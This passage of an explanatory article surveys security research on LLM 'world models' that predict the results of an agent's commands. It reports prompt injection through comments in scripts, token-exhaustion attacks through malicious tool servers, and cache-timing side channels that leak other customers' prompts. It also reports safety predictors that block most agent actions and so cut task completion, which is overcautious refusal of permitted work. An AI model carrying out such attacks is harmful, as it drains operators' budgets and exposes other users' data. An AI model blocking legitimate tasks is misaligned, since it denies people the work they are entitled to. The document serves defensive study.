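A wrong prediction can also damage the real system, because the agent acts on the prediction. In one example from Imgrund and colleagues, a cleanup script deletes everything in a folder whose location comes from a setting on the machine. The world model simulates the script as if the machine had this setting, as an automated build server would. The setting is missing on the agent's machine, so the script deletes system programs instead.

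To measure how often predictions fail, the researchers had a free language model, MiMo V2.5, write 100 short scripts in each of seven categories. They chose a free model to imitate an attacker with limited resources. They ran every script in a sandbox with limits of 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory, then asked the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model and CWM to predict the exit code and the exact output after 30 seconds. The table shows how often each was right:

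| What the scripts contain | Qwen exit code | Qwen output | CWM exit code | CWM output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Embedded instructions to the model | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Random or unpredictable order | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Details that depend on software versions | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
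| Facts about the network, time or devices | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All 700 scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

Neither model helps an agent much in predicting when a command will fail, though their overall accuracy on exit codes makes them look better at this than they are. Of the 700 scripts, 612 finished normally, so a program that always predicted success would be right 87% of the time. That is more accurate than CWM and almost as accurate as Qwen-AgentWorld. Only 13 scripts ended with an ordinary error, and Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code for 31% of them and CWM for 8%.

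The output scores, on the other hand, probably make the models look more dangerous than they are. The paper's abstract reports that attackers can cause mispredictions up to 95% of the time, which corresponds to Qwen-AgentWorld's 5% accuracy on facts about the outside world. But the researchers required an exact match, so a clock time off by one second would count as a failure even if it didn't affect the agent's decision. The test may also have put CWM at a disadvantage, because both models received the prompt that the Qwen Team had written for its own model.

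Both models predicted output most accurately on scripts with embedded instructions, an attack that often works on ordinary language models. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that training a model to simulate programs teaches it to ignore comments, which have no effect when a program runs. This weakens the case that a hidden instruction could easily extract a key from the context, but does not rule it out. CWM still got 45% of those outputs wrong and, in an example the researchers examined closely, followed a comment telling it to print "error".

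### Programs that never finish

A world model can approve a program that would tie up the real machine indefinitely. Because of the halting problem, no model can predict the running time of every program, but Qwen-AgentWorld and CWM also did badly on programs that a programmer might recognize as needing too much time or memory. Of the 75 scripts that exceeded the time or memory limit, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right exit code for 49% and CWM for 1%.

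One script computed a mathematical function by such a slow method that a real run had not finished after an hour. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct result, 65,533, perhaps because it had memorized the value, and CWM predicted 5. An agent that trusted either prediction would have started the script and waited.

In another test, with a one-hour limit, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted less than a second for 19% of the scripts, and CWM did so for 90%. When the hour ended, 21% of the scripts were still running. These figures probably cover only the 100 scripts with heavy computation, because 21% of all 700 would be 147 scripts, and only 75 had exceeded a limit in the first 30 seconds.

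A program can also overload the simulator. A script of a few lines can print the same word a million times. When asked to predict that output, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote the word 18,380 times and never reached the exit code, and CWM timed out. Providers charge for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads or writes, so the operator pays for the predicted output when the simulator writes it and again when the agent reads it.

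### More real state, more to leak

Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the world model more information about the machine, such as its operating system, processor and current load, and letting it look up other facts as needed. In one example supporting this recommendation, a script used an option that exists only in recent versions of a common tool. Both models could interpret the option, but neither had information showing that the test machine had an older version, on which the script failed. Another script checked a network connection that did not exist, and both models reported that it was working.

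The simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) has access to a structured record of the session's state and a memory of what the session has already shown. Its instructions require it to keep anything created, listed or revealed earlier consistent in later predictions.

Supplying more real state should make the model's predictions more accurate, but it also gives the model more to leak. This is an inference, since neither paper measures it. A fact that improves accuracy more is not necessarily more sensitive. A software version improves many predictions and is rarely secret, although it could help an attacker choose an exploit. The full contents of the agent's files might improve only a few predictions and could include customer records or passwords. An owner could start with the facts that correct the most errors and apply the permission rule to the rest, so that a scenario from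 an outsider's file cannot make the model look up anything the outsider may not read.

### Do any agents rely on these predictions?

When they wrote their paper, Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on a world model, and it is unclear whether one has appeared since. Research prototypes do exist. *SafePred* (2026) predicts the risks of an action before an agent carries it out on a computer, and *SeerGuard* (2026) does the same for agents that operate phones.

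Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the general approach in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using four ordinary language models as both agents and predictors. In one version, the agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In another, the predictor checked the agent's actions and blocked any that looked unsafe.

On digital office tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four agents by between 3 and 10 points out of 100, but three of them completed less of their work. On simulated household tasks, it increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one agent. Blocking also used about 850,000 tokens per digital task, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without checking. On the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many tokens as no checking. A simulator that checks every step therefore uses many more tokens even when nobody is attacking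 it.

Zhao and colleagues also gave one agent inverted predictions. Its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A system can score well on safety by blocking nearly everything. With real sandbox results instead of predictions, the agent's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. For that agent, at least, more accurate answers about single actions would not have been enough to make the whole task safer.

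### Attacks that run up the bill

Most measurements of token exhaustion involve agents that use ordinary tools, such as a search service, rather than world models. The mechanism is similar because the agent has to read whatever the tool or world model returns.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool server that steered agents into long, wordy series of tool calls. Across six language models, it raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent could still return the correct final answer, so a user who looked only at the answer would not notice the attack.

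Agents usually keep earlier results in their context and read them again at every later step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input over N calls, where P is the length of the opening prompt and T is the length of each result:

N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2.

If P and T are both 1,000 tokens, 20 calls use 210,000 tokens and 40 calls use 820,000. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the total, even though each result stays the same length.

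Zhang and colleagues found that one of 243 test sessions processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call contained. The ratio is so large partly because the sessions began with a message of only 2 to 10 tokens. Cost is a better measure of the damage. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive ordinary session, which cost 2.5 cents. This is a nuisance for one user, but a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would notice the expense.

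Attacks on realistic agents may achieve less. Zhang and colleagues cite a multiple of 6 to 7 for Clawdrain, an attack that used a malicious add-on for the OpenClaw agent running a commercial model. *Clawdrain* (2026) points out that tests of such attacks rarely measure resource use separately from whether the agent finished the task, answered correctly or showed the user any sign of trouble. The multiples are also hard to compare because each study uses a different baseline.

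### Three token limits

Imgrund and colleagues propose limits on the tokens a world model uses for reasoning, the tokens it outputs and the tokens the agent reads back. The system can enforce all three without predicting anything about the program. It can count the input tokens before a call starts and set a maximum for the output, which limits the total tokens the call can use.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds a defense on this fact. A gateway that the agent cannot bypass calculates the most tokens each call could use and reserves that number from a fixed budget. Error recovery draws on a separate pool that nobody can refill during the task, so an attacker cannot get more tokens by making the agent fail repeatedly. The guarantee depends on the gateway being secure and covers only tokens, so time limits on tools need separate enforcement.

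A limit on reasoning stops the model from thinking indefinitely about a difficult script, but difficult scripts most need careful simulation. Imgrund and colleagues do not test how much a tighter limit would reduce accuracy.

A limit on output would have stopped Qwen-AgentWorld long before it wrote "hello" 18,380 times, but it would not have produced a useful prediction. The agent therefore needs a rule for incomplete predictions. If it runs the command anyway, an attacker can place a harmful step after a long stretch of harmless output. Refusing to run it would also block legitimate programs that print long logs. Running the command in a real sandbox would be a better fallback, though it would take more computing time. If an outsider can see that a prediction hit the limit, that can leak information about the context, just as a timeout can.

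The limit on what the agent reads back saves the most, because the agent may read the same text many times. If each "hello" were one token and the agent kept all 18,380 through 20 later calls, it would read about 368,000 tokens. Keeping only 1,000 would reduce that to 20,000. It is hard to choose which 1,000 to keep, since an error message may come at the end.

Zhang and colleagues tested this choice on 12 tasks that required information from earlier steps, using models from two providers. Agents that deleted old results completed 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider. Agents that kept short summaries of the facts completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. On a different set of tasks, keeping all results in full cost 21% to 30% more than keeping summaries. A summary written by fixed rules therefore seems a better limit than deletion, although 12 tasks are a small sample and the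 tests did not involve simulated output.

A fixed spending limit can also stop legitimate work. With a limit of 10 cents per task, an agent completed 13 of 24 long tasks. When the software around it allowed more spending after verifying progress, the agent completed 22. Raising the limit this way requires a reliable progress check, because an attacker would gain from making an endless task look productive.

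Imgrund and colleagues also recommend limiting the real program's time and memory, and suggest that the world model's prediction could help set the limits. Given their own results, a fixed limit chosen without the model would be safer. If the model predicted one second for a program that needs 20 minutes, the system would kill the program almost immediately, and a half-finished program can leave the machine in an unexpected state.

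They also suggest detecting programs with unpredictable results by asking the world model for several predictions and comparing them. This conflicts with the token limits, because five predictions from a 30,000-token prompt require 150,000 tokens of input. A provider can reduce the computation by reusing its work on the repeated prompt, but this creates a different leak.

### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

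When two prompts begin with the same text, a provider can cache its calculations for that text and reuse them, so the second request costs less and its first token arrives sooner. World models can benefit greatly from this. During part of its training, Qwen-AgentWorld often processed tens of thousands of input tokens to produce a few hundred or a few thousand, and each prompt in a session repeats most of the previous one.

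If different customers share the cache, a fast response shows that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker could use this to test guesses about another customer's prompt. For a world model, the prompt would include a description of that customer's machine and a history of the agent's commands.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers of ordinary language models for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters and compared 250 response times for prompts that should have been in the cache with 250 for prompts that should not. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between all customers. After they reported this, at least five providers made changes. The audit did not reconstruct anyone's prompt.

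A year later the problem had reappeared one level up. In tests from November and December 2025, Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept separate accounts' caches apart when customers contacted them directly. But many people reach these providers through OpenRouter, a gateway that by default sends everyone's requests under its own account. The providers therefore treated all of its users as one customer:

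| Provider | Direct, different accounts | Through OpenRouter, different accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Reported on 100% of requests |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Reported on 4.8% of requests |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Detected from response times |

Only the Fireworks result came from timing. The other two came from a field in the response that gives the number of tokens read from the cache, so an attacker would not need to measure the delay. Fahey tested one model per provider and used random prompts, so his tests don't show how much an attacker could learn about real prompts. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

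The sharing disappeared when OpenRouter's users supplied their own provider accounts. Fahey also proposes that gateways send a separate identifier for each user, so that providers can keep users' caches separate. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a conflict between privacy and the savings from sharing, and notes that caches that match similar prompts, not just identical ones, also leak information through timing.

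That conflict should be milder for world models than for many other services. Most of the text that a world model processes repeatedly comes from a single session, so a separate cache for each account would keep most of the savings. Different customers would share only the fixed instructions at the start of the prompt, which don't need to contain secrets.
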